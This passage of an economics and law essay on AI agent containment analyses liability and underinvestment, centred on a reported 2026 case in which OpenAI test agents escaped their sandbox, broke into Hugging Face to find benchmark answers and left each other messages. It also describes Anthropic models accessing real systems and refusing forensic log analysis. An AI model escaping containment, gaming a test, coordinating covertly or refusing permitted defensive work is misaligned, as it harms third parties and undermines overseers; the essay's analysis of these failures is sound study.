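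- If only one pays, it bears $290,000: the $190,000 it spent, plus an expected $100,000 from its neighbour.

If a company's neighbour pays for protection, paying too reduces the company's expected cost from $200,000 to $190,000. If the neighbour doesn't pay, paying raises the company's expected cost by $10,000. Two sensible companies can therefore both stay unprotected, even though each would be $90,000 better off if both paid. Kunreuther and Heal also found that in larger groups, a few companies paying can sometimes lead the rest to pay, which is a reason to start with the best-connected ones.

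The economist Hal Varian studied free riding, in which people benefit from a protection that others pay for. He found that when security depends on everyone's combined effort, only the party that gains most relative to its costs contributes. When security depends on the least careful party, the one with the least to gain sets the level for everyone. Agent containment has elements of both. Many companies can use an open-source sandbox and leave others to look for its flaws, and one leaked password can undo the precautions of everyone who trusts the account.

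Interdependence can also lead firms to spend too much. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extends the Gordon–Loeb model to cover attacks that defences divert to other targets. If a stronger gateway only sends a hijacker to another company, the buyer gains more than society does. This applies best to attackers who choose among many similar targets. An agent that escapes while trying to finish a particular task may have only one target, as in the Hugging Face case.

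### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to measure their full ability. The agents got out of OpenAI's isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. They were looking for the answers to the test.

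According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running without its usual safeguards, also took part. The dates below come mainly from that report, which OpenAI prepared with help from outside security advisers.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in OpenAI's research environment obtain forbidden internet access; around this time, an internal team notices some of it |
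| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that agents have taken over an internal service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
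| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads the company to connect its agents with the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face dates the campaign from 9 July because it counts the agents' preparations elsewhere. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, over a little more than four days.

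According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained what amounted to administrator access to one cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took passwords and keys for other internal services. The damage to customers was much smaller. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, along with operational records of searches. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

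Hugging Face detected the breach itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the detection to an alert system in which language models sort through security signals. OpenAI knew much less at that stage. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

The agents also exploited other people's lapses, much as Kunreuther and Heal's model would suggest. They found working Hugging Face passwords that users had left in a public dataset, and launched the attack from an application that a customer of the sandbox company Modal had left open to the internet. Modal's own isolation held. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the incident affected four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face could not have prevented any of those lapses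 just by spending more on its own defences, though its systems also had flaws, which it has since fixed.

### Who cleaned up, and at what cost

Hugging Face did the first and most urgent work. It closed the flaws, removed the agents' access, replaced stolen credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Rob T. Lee's article for SANS, a security training organisation, adds that Hugging Face contained the breach before OpenAI made contact. The team then rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't tell scattered benchmark code from malicious software. Lee was well placed to know this, because he co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed.

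Other AI companies' safety rules made the attack harder to analyse. Hugging Face tried using Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai and ran it on its own computers. A smaller victim might not have had the computers or staff to do that.

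OpenAI's clean-up began later but was also large. The company used 3 million GPU-hours to search more than 7 billion log entries. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) reports that three infrastructure experts valued that computing at between $4 million and $15 million, and considers $7 million a safe guess. This may not have been extra spending, since OpenAI could have moved the computing from research. The estimate leaves out salaries, advisers and the rebuilding of OpenAI's own systems.

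Hugging Face's costs are harder to estimate because its disclosure describes the work but not what it cost. The best-known figure is the $100 million worth of computing power that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, requested from OpenAI, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* adds that he wanted computing rather than cash, that the Hugging Face community would use it to build cyber-defences, and that he had not filed a lawsuit. The request was not a measure of Hugging Face's losses, and it probably far exceeds the company's direct costs.

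The breach did not ruin the company. In September, Fortune's *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026) covered the company's $13 billion sale to Nvidia and gave its size as 18 million individual users and 200,000 business clients. The sale doesn't show that the harm was trivial, because nobody can know what the company would have sold for without the breach. But this victim had far more resources than most third parties would.

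### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first stopped the tests, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and it has removed the service that the agents used to get out. It is also extending automated monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions across training and testing, only some of which it monitored before.

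OpenAI staff now have clearer authority to stop an experiment. The company aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the work. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the new safeguards will add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" in developing them but did not say how much it spent.

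Not all of this resulted from the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to it, and by then another unreleased model, Astra, had crossed the company's threshold for critical cybersecurity risk, at which its policy called for a pause in development. In mid-August, OpenAI's largest planned training runs of one important type were still on hold.

### Underinvestment or an unforeseen fault?

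A firm can hardly budget for a danger it doesn't know about, and much of the breach was hard to foresee. The agents exploited flaws that the software's maker did not know about, and they cooperated across separate tests by leaving each other messages, which nobody had designed them to do. OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

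By early July, however, OpenAI had good reason to know. An internal team had seen the agents' messages and the forbidden internet access in May. Responders had linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test in June, and had found a serious compromise of an internal service on 5 July. The company resumed testing two days later, after fixing the flaws it had found. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how significant the messages were at the time. OpenAI now concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

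OpenAI also had better tools available. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Its commercial coding product already had a feature in which a second model reviews risky actions, and in preliminary experiments that feature would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI had a fair reason to switch off safeguards that block hacking, since they would have spoiled the measurement, but that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm. Delangue, speaking as the victim, told Forlini that checking agents' logs constantly was "101 of agent monitoring", and OpenAI's own estimate supports him.

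What OpenAI noticed and missed also fits the theory of externalities. The outage that disrupted its own research led to an investigation and repairs within two days. The intrusion into someone else's infrastructure went unnoticed for days, until agents interfering with OpenAI's own infrastructure set off the alert that exposed the breach. A company that weighs mainly its own losses would build its alarms this way, but so would a well-meaning company, because it can put sensors only on its own machines.

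The evidence therefore points more clearly to underinvestment in monitoring and in the authority to stop a test than in the sandbox itself. It does not establish the cause. OpenAI may have discounted harm to outsiders, or it may have misjudged the chance of that harm. As the worked example showed, a mistaken estimate alone can cut spending drastically. Making a company pay for outsiders' losses corrects the discounting, while better testing and shared incident reports do more to correct the misjudgment.

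OpenAI's later spending doesn't settle the matter either. After July, it accepted a 20% increase in the computing cost of parts of its training, which it had not done before. It may have been underspending all along, it may have learned something from the breach, or a public scandal may have made the same risk more expensive. Probably all three contributed.

### Other third parties

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three cases of Claude models getting into real systems without authorisation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the cases affected three different organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that the models had an open internet connection because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The models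 did not need an unknown software flaw to get out, and checking the connection beforehand would have been cheap.

The review covered 141,006 test runs, or about 47,000 for each incident it found. A developer could reasonably ignore such a small risk in a single run, but developers do so many runs that rare failures add up. The State of AI, a news site and a weaker source than Anthropic's own account, dates the earliest incidents to April and reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, which means nobody counted those losses for months.

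Some Hugging Face users had also been affected earlier, on 26 May, when OpenAI's agents created material under their accounts using access tokens the users had accidentally published online. OpenAI has found no link between this episode and the July breach. Although the users had been careless with their tokens, they had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's research.

These cases all come from developers' research and testing, where models often run with fewer safeguards than customers get, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary deployments harm outsiders. The gym assistant is one of the few examples with a clear victim. Small harms like this may be common and go unrecorded, because people rarely investigate why they moved down a waiting list.

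### Does reputation already do the job?

A defender of the market could reply that developers have plenty to lose from harm to outsiders, and that OpenAI and Anthropic behaved as though they did. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when the breach happened, and Forlini expected its handling of the breach to affect the opening share price. The company published a long technical account, sent staff to explain the incident at a security conference, and brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the models' behaviour. Anthropic searched its records and disclosed what it found, even though most of the victims apparently knew nothing.

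A company that expects to need another company in the future also has a reason to treat it decently now, even without a contract that covers escaped agents. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, the two exchanged evidence during the investigation, and both depend on much the same community of researchers.

Imperfect discipline of this kind can do a lot of good. In the worked example, suppose a breach also cost the company $1 million in lost business. It would then do best to spend about $34,700 on containment instead of $21,600, and total expected cost, excluding the lost business, would fall from $148,100 to about $124,200. That closes about three-quarters of the gap with the best outcome for everyone, even though the company would still lose less from a breach than its victims.

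But reputation only deters harm when people find out who caused it. If outsiders traced only one breach in three to the company, its expected loss of business would fall to about $333,000, and it would spend about $26,500 on containment. Total expected cost would then be about $136,100, which closes less than two-fifths of the gap. Tracing the July breach depended on a capable victim, Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion, recovered the agents' logs and published what it knew. Even then, Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were until OpenAI got in touch.

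Timing weakens the argument further. Anthropic found its incidents after a competitor's scandal, months after the first of them occurred, so fear of a bad reputation had not prompted the same search earlier. Customers who dislike one developer's record also have fewer alternatives once several developers have had similar accidents. Forlini calls the problem industry-wide, which is fair but also convenient for any developer whose agents have broken into somebody's systems.

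Smaller deployers face much less of this pressure. Journalists follow OpenAI closely, but few people would recognise the name of a small company whose booking agent deletes a stranger's reservation. The stranger may not be a customer who can take their business elsewhere, and the company may never need anything from them again.

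## Whom does the law make pay when an agent does harm?

When an agent causes a loss, the deployer may first seek compensation under its contract with the model developer, which usually provides very little. With some exceptions, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern business use of its models and related tools, bar both sides from recovering indirect losses such as lost profits or lost data, and cap what either owes the other at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. The liability clause is reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' legal terms.

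OpenAI's business terms are similar. ConductAtlas (2026) quotes a clause that bars both sides from claiming indirect damages. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary and so a weaker source, gives the cap as 12 months' payments and says disputes go to binding arbitration instead of court. Cohere's cap is also 12 months' fees, according to ConductAtlas. Consumers can recover less. Anthropic's consumer terms, which ConductAtlas also quotes, cap a claim at the greater of six months' fees or $100, so someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120.

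The contracts also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover the cost of legal claims against another party. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) cover customers of its programming interface, with exceptions, against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property. This does not help a deployer whose agent has broken into a server. Anthropic's customers indemnify the company, and according to ConductAtlas, this covers third-party claims that arise from the customers' own inputs or from breaches of Anthropic's policies.

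Suppose a deployer pays $50,000 a year for a model. Its agent deletes records at another company, which sues the deployer and wins $1 million. Even if the deployer can prove that the developer broke their contract, the contract's liability cap limits its claim to $50,000, and it may get nothing if the loss counts as indirect. The deployer therefore bears at least 95% of the loss. Because the cap depends on what the customer spent on the model and not on what the agent can access, an agent that costs $20 a month to run can do damage far above the cap if it has an administrator's password.

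Deployers may have good reasons to accept such terms. If a developer covered its customers' accidents, it would have to charge careful customers for the accidents of careless ones, because it can't see what access each customer gives its agents. Large customers can also negotiate better terms. But under the standard terms, a developer has little to lose from its customers' accidents except their business.

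None of these terms bind a third party, because a contract binds only those who agree to it. The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list never accepted anyone's terms, so no cap applies to that person's claim. The deployer's own users may have no contract with the developer either. Under xAI's business agreement, a customer is responsible to xAI for each of its end users, and those users have no direct contract with xAI. The terms can still affect who ultimately pays. If a victim sues the developer over something the deployer told the agent to do, the developer can use the indemnity to recover the money from the deployer, provided the deployer has it.

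### The deployer answers for its software

In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy, set out elsewhere on the site, did not allow this, and the airline refused him a refund. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and in February 2024 won about C$812, including interest and fees.

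Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a weak precedent because other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal. Moffatt was also a customer who relied on what the airline told him, so he could easily show that it owed him a duty of care. A stranger harmed by an agent would have to establish that duty some other way. But the ruling's basic point, that the airline was responsible for what its chatbot said, is hard to dispute, because software has no money and can't be sued.

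California has put a similar rule into statute. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). It can still raise other defences, including that it could not have foreseen the harm, that it did not cause it, or that someone else was partly to blame.

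### Negligence or strict liability?

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American courts often describe reasonable care using Judge Learned Hand's test, under which a company is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

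In principle, either rule can correct underinvestment. In the earlier worked example, the best amount for everyone was about $53,200 of containment. A strictly liable company would spend that much because it would bear all the losses. A company under a negligence rule would do the same if the court set the standard of care at that amount. Meeting the standard would cost it about $69,000, including its own expected loss, while falling short would cost it at least $116,500.

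The rules differ in who pays for the accidents that still happen. Under negligence, third parties would bear their expected loss of $47,400 themselves, because the company had taken enough care to avoid liability. Negligence also depends on the court knowing the right standard of care. If a court accepted an industry custom of spending $30,000 as sufficient care, the company would have no reason to spend more.

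For now, American victims of agents will mostly have to prove negligence. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* quotes Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, who doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if judges regard AI as socially useful. A victim would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, although there is no settled standard of reasonable practice yet. Calo still expects negligence law to encourage better controls, as it has in computer security.

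Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness, because even a well-built agent makes mistakes. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, suggests borrowing a doctrine from medical malpractice that lets patients collect damages for a lost chance of recovery. Suppose better monitoring would have cut the chance of a breach from 10% to 4%. If a breach happens, the probability that poor monitoring caused it is 60%, so a victim who lost $3 million would receive $1.8 million.

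Victims will not always need to understand how the model works to prove fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. The same may be true when an agent breaks into a stranger's server.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, go further and want investigators to focus on managers' decisions. They argue that anyone who starts by asking why OpenAI's models misbehaved risks building the company's defence for it. Investigators can establish negligence without any theory of machine behaviour by asking ordinary questions, such as who loosened the safeguards and who resumed the tests on 7 July. This is persuasive, but investigators can answer those questions largely because OpenAI published so much. As Nguyen and colleagues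 acknowledge, nearly everything known about the breach comes from a handful of documents and a conference talk. A small deployer is unlikely to publish anything comparable.

Agents also tend to cause financial losses, which negligence law covers poorly. American courts often refuse to make a careless stranger pay for financial losses that involve no injury or property damage. A business that spends heavily on checking its servers may therefore have a better claim under a computer-crime statute. California's statute lets the owner of a computer system recover the reasonable cost of finding out whether an intruder altered it.

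### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects, and unlike its 1985 predecessor, it expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It doesn't cover free and open-source software that the developer supplies outside any commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product, as a vendor might with an open-source sandbox, is liable for the software's defects.

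A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements and whether the product can keep learning after its release. A victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causation that the victim has shown to be likely. Manufacturers can't use contract terms to exclude or limit this liability.

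The directive is much narrower about who can claim and for what. Only natural persons have the right to compensation, for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and a data leak doesn't count as destruction or corruption.

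If an agent from a defective product wiped a stranger's family photographs, the stranger could claim the cost of recovering them. The gym customer could not have claimed for the lost place even if the gym had been in Europe. Hugging Face could not have used the new rules in a case like the July breach either, because it is a company, its servers are professional property, and most of its losses were the costs of investigation and rebuilding. Most of the agents also ran on a research model that OpenAI never put on the market.

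The directive targets manufacturers, so it generally doesn't reach a deployer that only uses an agent in its own business. A deployer that substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market can count as a manufacturer. Otherwise, a victim has to sue the deployer under national law and usually has to prove fault. The EU considered a separate law that would have helped victims by presuming causation in such cases, but withdrew the proposal.

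### The case against OpenAI

On 29 September 2026 a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach. According to CNBC, the suit appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm from its rogue systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation. LASST does not seek damages, and Hugging Face is not a party to the suit.

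LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law. It is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue over unlawful business practices. LASST also argues that it is unfair for OpenAI to impose the costs of its unsafe decisions on others, which economists would call an externality. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

LASST faces two main difficulties. It has to show that the breach caused it a loss, and it says it had to divert staff and money to respond. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST must also prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's claim that OpenAI staff caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". California's ban on blaming the AI doesn't establish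 that OpenAI knew. The warnings that OpenAI received in May, June and early July will probably matter more.

No ruling had been reported by early December. Even if LASST wins, Hugging Face will not recover its clean-up costs through this suit. A court order could still change OpenAI's incentives, because OpenAI would risk being held in contempt if it broke the order.

### Federal and state investigations

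The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The investigation began in the summer and concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which relays reports from CBS and ABC. Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026) reported in mid-October that the FTC had since subpoenaed both companies. A Senate subcommittee is also investigating OpenAI.

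Alabama's attorney general acted early among the states, announcing a subpoena in August over what the office called OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California opened an investigation in September and served its own subpoena around the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Montana is also investigating, and Florida has asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

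The most recent state investigation is in Delaware. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that the state's Department of Justice had served a subpoena, a year after the department approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure.

A subpoena is a demand for information, and none of these reports describes a finding of wrongdoing. The FTC also has limited power to punish a first offence, because it can usually seek civil penalties only when a company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. Any penalty would go to the government, so it might deter careless testing without compensating anyone.

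### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Economists who study law often recommend holding liable the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Suppose a flaw in a model causes $1,000 of expected harm a year at each of 10,000 deployers, or $10 million in total. The developer could fix it for $2 million, while the deployers could guard against it for $600 each, or $6 million in total. Either precaution would cost less than the harm, but the developer's is cheaper, so under this rule the developer should be liable.

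Suppose one deployer gives its agent permission to delete records that the agent only needs to read. The deployer should pay for any resulting harm, because it can correct the permission in ten minutes, while the developer could prevent the harm only by restricting every customer's agents, including those that need to delete things.

Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven, thinks the developer is generally in the best position to prevent harm. The developer chooses the training data, the design and the safeguards, and outsiders can rarely find or repair a defect in a model. It can also spread the cost of safety over all its customers through its prices. But he would hold users responsible when they understand a risk and take it anyway, such as a doctor who treats a patient based solely on a chatbot's analysis. If developers had to pay for every misuse, they might withhold tools that are imperfect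 but useful.

Developers have a duty to warn users, but warnings work less well when an agent acts on outsiders. A warning can make the deployer more careful, but it gives an outsider no chance to avoid the harm. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) similarly distinguishes a driver who chooses to use an autonomous car from a hospital patient who doesn't know that AI is involved in their care.

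Herbosch wants some changes to the law but does not think it needs to be rebuilt for AI. American law is strict about manufacturing defects, such as a faulty sensor, and more lenient about design defects, where the victim generally has to show that a safer design was reasonably possible. Courts usually treat harmful AI outputs as design defects. Herbosch would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for it. This would have little bearing on the July breach, where the main failures were in the test environment and the response to alarms.

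### When making the operator liable helps

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, use a mathematical model to compare making the developer liable with making the operator (the user of the AI system) liable. The operator can take a risky action that earns it *V* but sometimes costs third parties *H*, which is larger than *V*. Before deciding, it can buy advice from an AI system. With probability *p* the system is reliable and its advice is correct. Otherwise the advice is no better than a coin toss, so overall it is correct with probability

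*p* + (1 − *p*)/2

The operator can pay for a check that sometimes exposes an unreliable system. The developer can spend money to raise *p*, but the operator can't see how much the developer has spent.

For example, suppose a company is considering a software update that would earn it $10,000 but has a 20% chance of being faulty. A faulty update would cost third parties $100,000. The company's AI system is reliable 60% of the time, so its advice is correct 80% of the time. If it recommends the update, the chance of a fault falls to about 6% and the expected harm to about $5,900, so going ahead is worthwhile. But if a check shows that the system was unreliable, the chance of a fault returns to 20% and the expected harm rises to $20,000, so the company should drop the update.

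If the company is liable, it will drop the update to avoid an expected net loss of $10,000. It would pay up to about $2,350 per recommended update for a check that catches 80% of unreliable advice. If the developer is liable, the company will install the update whatever the check shows, because it keeps the $10,000 gain and someone else pays for the harm. The company therefore has no reason to check, unless a faulty update would do more than $50,000 of damage to its reputation.

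Operator liability, however, gives the developer no reason to invest in accuracy. The developer isn't liable for harm, and customers won't pay more for a better system because they can't see how accurate it is. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability is better only when it is critical to make operators monitor the system. If the technology is already accurate enough to use without checks, the developer should be liable, so the best rule may change as AI improves.

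Improvements can also backfire. More accurate baseline technology can lead operators to stop checking while checks are still worthwhile, and better human checking can give the developer a reason to invest less. The economists also consider making the developer liable unless the operator failed to supervise. This rule further narrows the case for full operator liability, but it requires a court to be able to tell whether the operator supervised. For agents, logs from monitoring products could provide that evidence.

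The economists' model describes AI that advises a person, and they did not test it on agents. An agent may take hundreds of steps without anyone deciding on each one, so supervising it means setting its permissions and watching what it does. Because staff review is expensive and easy to cut, there is a good case for making deployers liable for access and oversight, at least while agents still need watching. Developers are better placed to bear liability for flaws in the AI model and for unsafe default settings. Lior similarly thinks that leading developers should often bear the main responsibility, and that hosts and deployers should share it when their choices contribute to the harm.

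The Hugging Face breach will not settle how to divide liability between developer and deployer, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents. It was therefore in the best position to prevent the harm on either argument.

### Defendants who can't pay and victims who don't sue

A company can't lose more to liability than it owns. In the worked example, suppose the company is strictly liable but has only $1.5 million in assets. A breach would cost it $1 million directly, leaving $500,000 for third parties who had lost $3 million. Because its losses are capped at $1.5 million, it would spend about $28,700 on containment instead of $53,200. A larger company could exploit this by running its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

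De Chiara and colleagues discuss an earlier model by Hay and Spier. In that model, making users liable is enough if they can pay for all the harm they cause and can see how much manufacturers invest in safety. If users can't pay in full, it may be better to make the manufacturer cover the shortfall. Applied to agents, this rule would give developers a reason to care who their customers are and how much access those customers give the agents. It would also raise prices for careful deployers, who would be paying for harm caused by customers that went bankrupt. Some harms could be too large for any developer to cover.

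When an agent does a small harm to many people, no individual has a good reason to sue, even if the total is large. A booking agent that costs 100,000 people $20 each does $2 million in damage, and most of the victims won't know an agent was involved. A class action can combine their claims if a lawyer can find the victims and show that they were harmed in the same way. Government agencies can act without waiting for a victim to sue, but they have limited staff and tend to choose prominent cases.

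Large victims may also decide not to sue. A company in Hugging Face's position may want to keep a customer or avoid disclosing its own security flaws in court.

If third parties recovered their losses in only one of every three breaches, the company in the example would spend about $34,700 on containment even under strict liability. Courts could in theory restore the full incentive by tripling the damages whenever a victim won. That would work if the company could pay the tripled damages, but a company with $1.5 million in assets couldn't pay $3 million, let alone $9 million.

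## Can a buyer tell whether a containment product works?

A deployer that must pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to buy good containment, but it can act on that reason only if it can tell good containment from bad.

### Lemons and silver bullets

"The Market for 'Lemons'", a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof, uses used cars to explain adverse selection, and the same reasoning applies to containment products. Suppose a buyer can't tell a strong sandbox from a weak one. The strong one costs its maker $8,000 per customer per year to supply and is worth $12,000 to the customer. The weak one costs $1,000 and is worth $3,000. A buyer who thinks half the products on sale are strong will pay at most the average value, $7,500. The strong product's maker can't cover its costs at that price, so it leaves the market. Once buyers realize this, they won't pay more than $3,000.

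Each customer who would have bought the strong product now buys the weak one, so the sale creates $2,000 of value instead of $4,000. The strong product stays on the market only if buyers think at least five in nine products on sale are strong.

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, applied this argument to his field in "Why Information Security Is Hard" (2001). Customers who can't tell a secure product from an insecure one won't pay extra for security, so a vendor that spends money on it is at a disadvantage. Daytona and E2B use different isolation but have the same list prices, which is consistent with this.

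Sellers in Akerlof's used-car market know which cars are faulty, but in "The Market for Silver Bullets" (2008), the financial cryptographer Ian Grigg argued that security vendors and their customers may both not know which products work. A vendor understands its own design but not what attackers will try next, and a customer who has had no breach can't tell whether the product stopped attackers or nobody attacked. Companies therefore copy each other and buy whatever counts as best practice, which at least protects them from blame.

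A buyer learns very little from a year without a breach. Suppose a customer of the strong sandbox has a 1% chance of a breach each year, and a customer of the weak one has a 10% chance. A buyer who starts out thinking either sandbox equally likely should be only 52% confident of having the strong one after a year without a breach, and 62% after five such years. By then the agents and the attacks will have changed. A vendor can pool the experience of all its customers, but only for breaches that they notice and report.

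If Anderson is right, the problem is to make vendors reveal what they know. If Grigg is right, somebody has to find out first.

### What sandbox sellers publish

Modal's *Best Code Execution Sandboxes for AI Agents in 2026* covers seven platforms and puts Modal first. Modal gives figures for scale, such as creating more than a million sandboxes in under a minute. It names the type of isolation technology each product uses but gives no measure of how well that technology resists attack. Modal also cites its SOC 2 Type II audit, in which an outside auditor checks a company's security controls over several months. Such an audit provides little evidence about whether code can get out of a sandbox.

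A customer can check a product's start-up time or price in an afternoon, but checking its isolation takes someone who knows how to break it. This helps explain why sellers compete on start-up time and price.

At least one public comparison measures isolation. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examines five products in six ways, with each product installed under the same conditions and left at its default settings. The table shows three of the results. Lower numbers are better in every column.

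| Product | Type of isolation | Risky system features within reach (of 14) | Details of the host computer leaked (of 28 checks) | Extra protections a customer can't add without changing the source code (of 6 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Software that imitates a kernel | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| E2B | Small virtual machine | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| microsandbox | Small virtual machine | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Daytona | Container | 11 | 10 | 5 |
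| arrakis | Small virtual machine | 12 | 1 | 0 |

Sellers advertise the type of isolation, but it is only a rough guide. Small virtual machines leaked less than the container did, but one of them also left the most risky features within reach. An attacker may not be able to exploit every feature within reach. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to combine the scores into an overall ranking because customers face different threats.

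How quickly a product adopts security fixes mattered a great deal, and customers can't always see it. E2B's self-hosted edition had installed the same version of its isolation engine by default for 399 days. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could not tell which version was running on E2B's hosted service, which most customers would rent. They also warn against reading too much into a clean record. The engine inside microsandbox had no published security flaws, but it had no continuous automated testing or academic study either, so perhaps nobody had looked for flaws.

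Their study covers a company running sandboxes on its own computers. It does not cover whether one customer's agent could reach another's on a shared service, which matters more to companies that rent sandboxes. Other comparisons have not been made. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for Apple computers, treats small virtual machines as stronger than containers. It leaves open how to rank Seatbelt, the macOS mechanism that Claude Code's sandbox uses, and says the question "deserves a study of its own".

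### A perfect score

VectorCertain, a small American company, sells a product called SecureAgent that reviews each action an agent proposes and blocks the dangerous ones. Its press release *An AI Escaped Its Sandbox, Emailed a Researcher* (2026) reports that SecureAgent stopped all 831 attempts to escape from a sandbox. VectorCertain calls itself the only company to have "independently validated" such a result.

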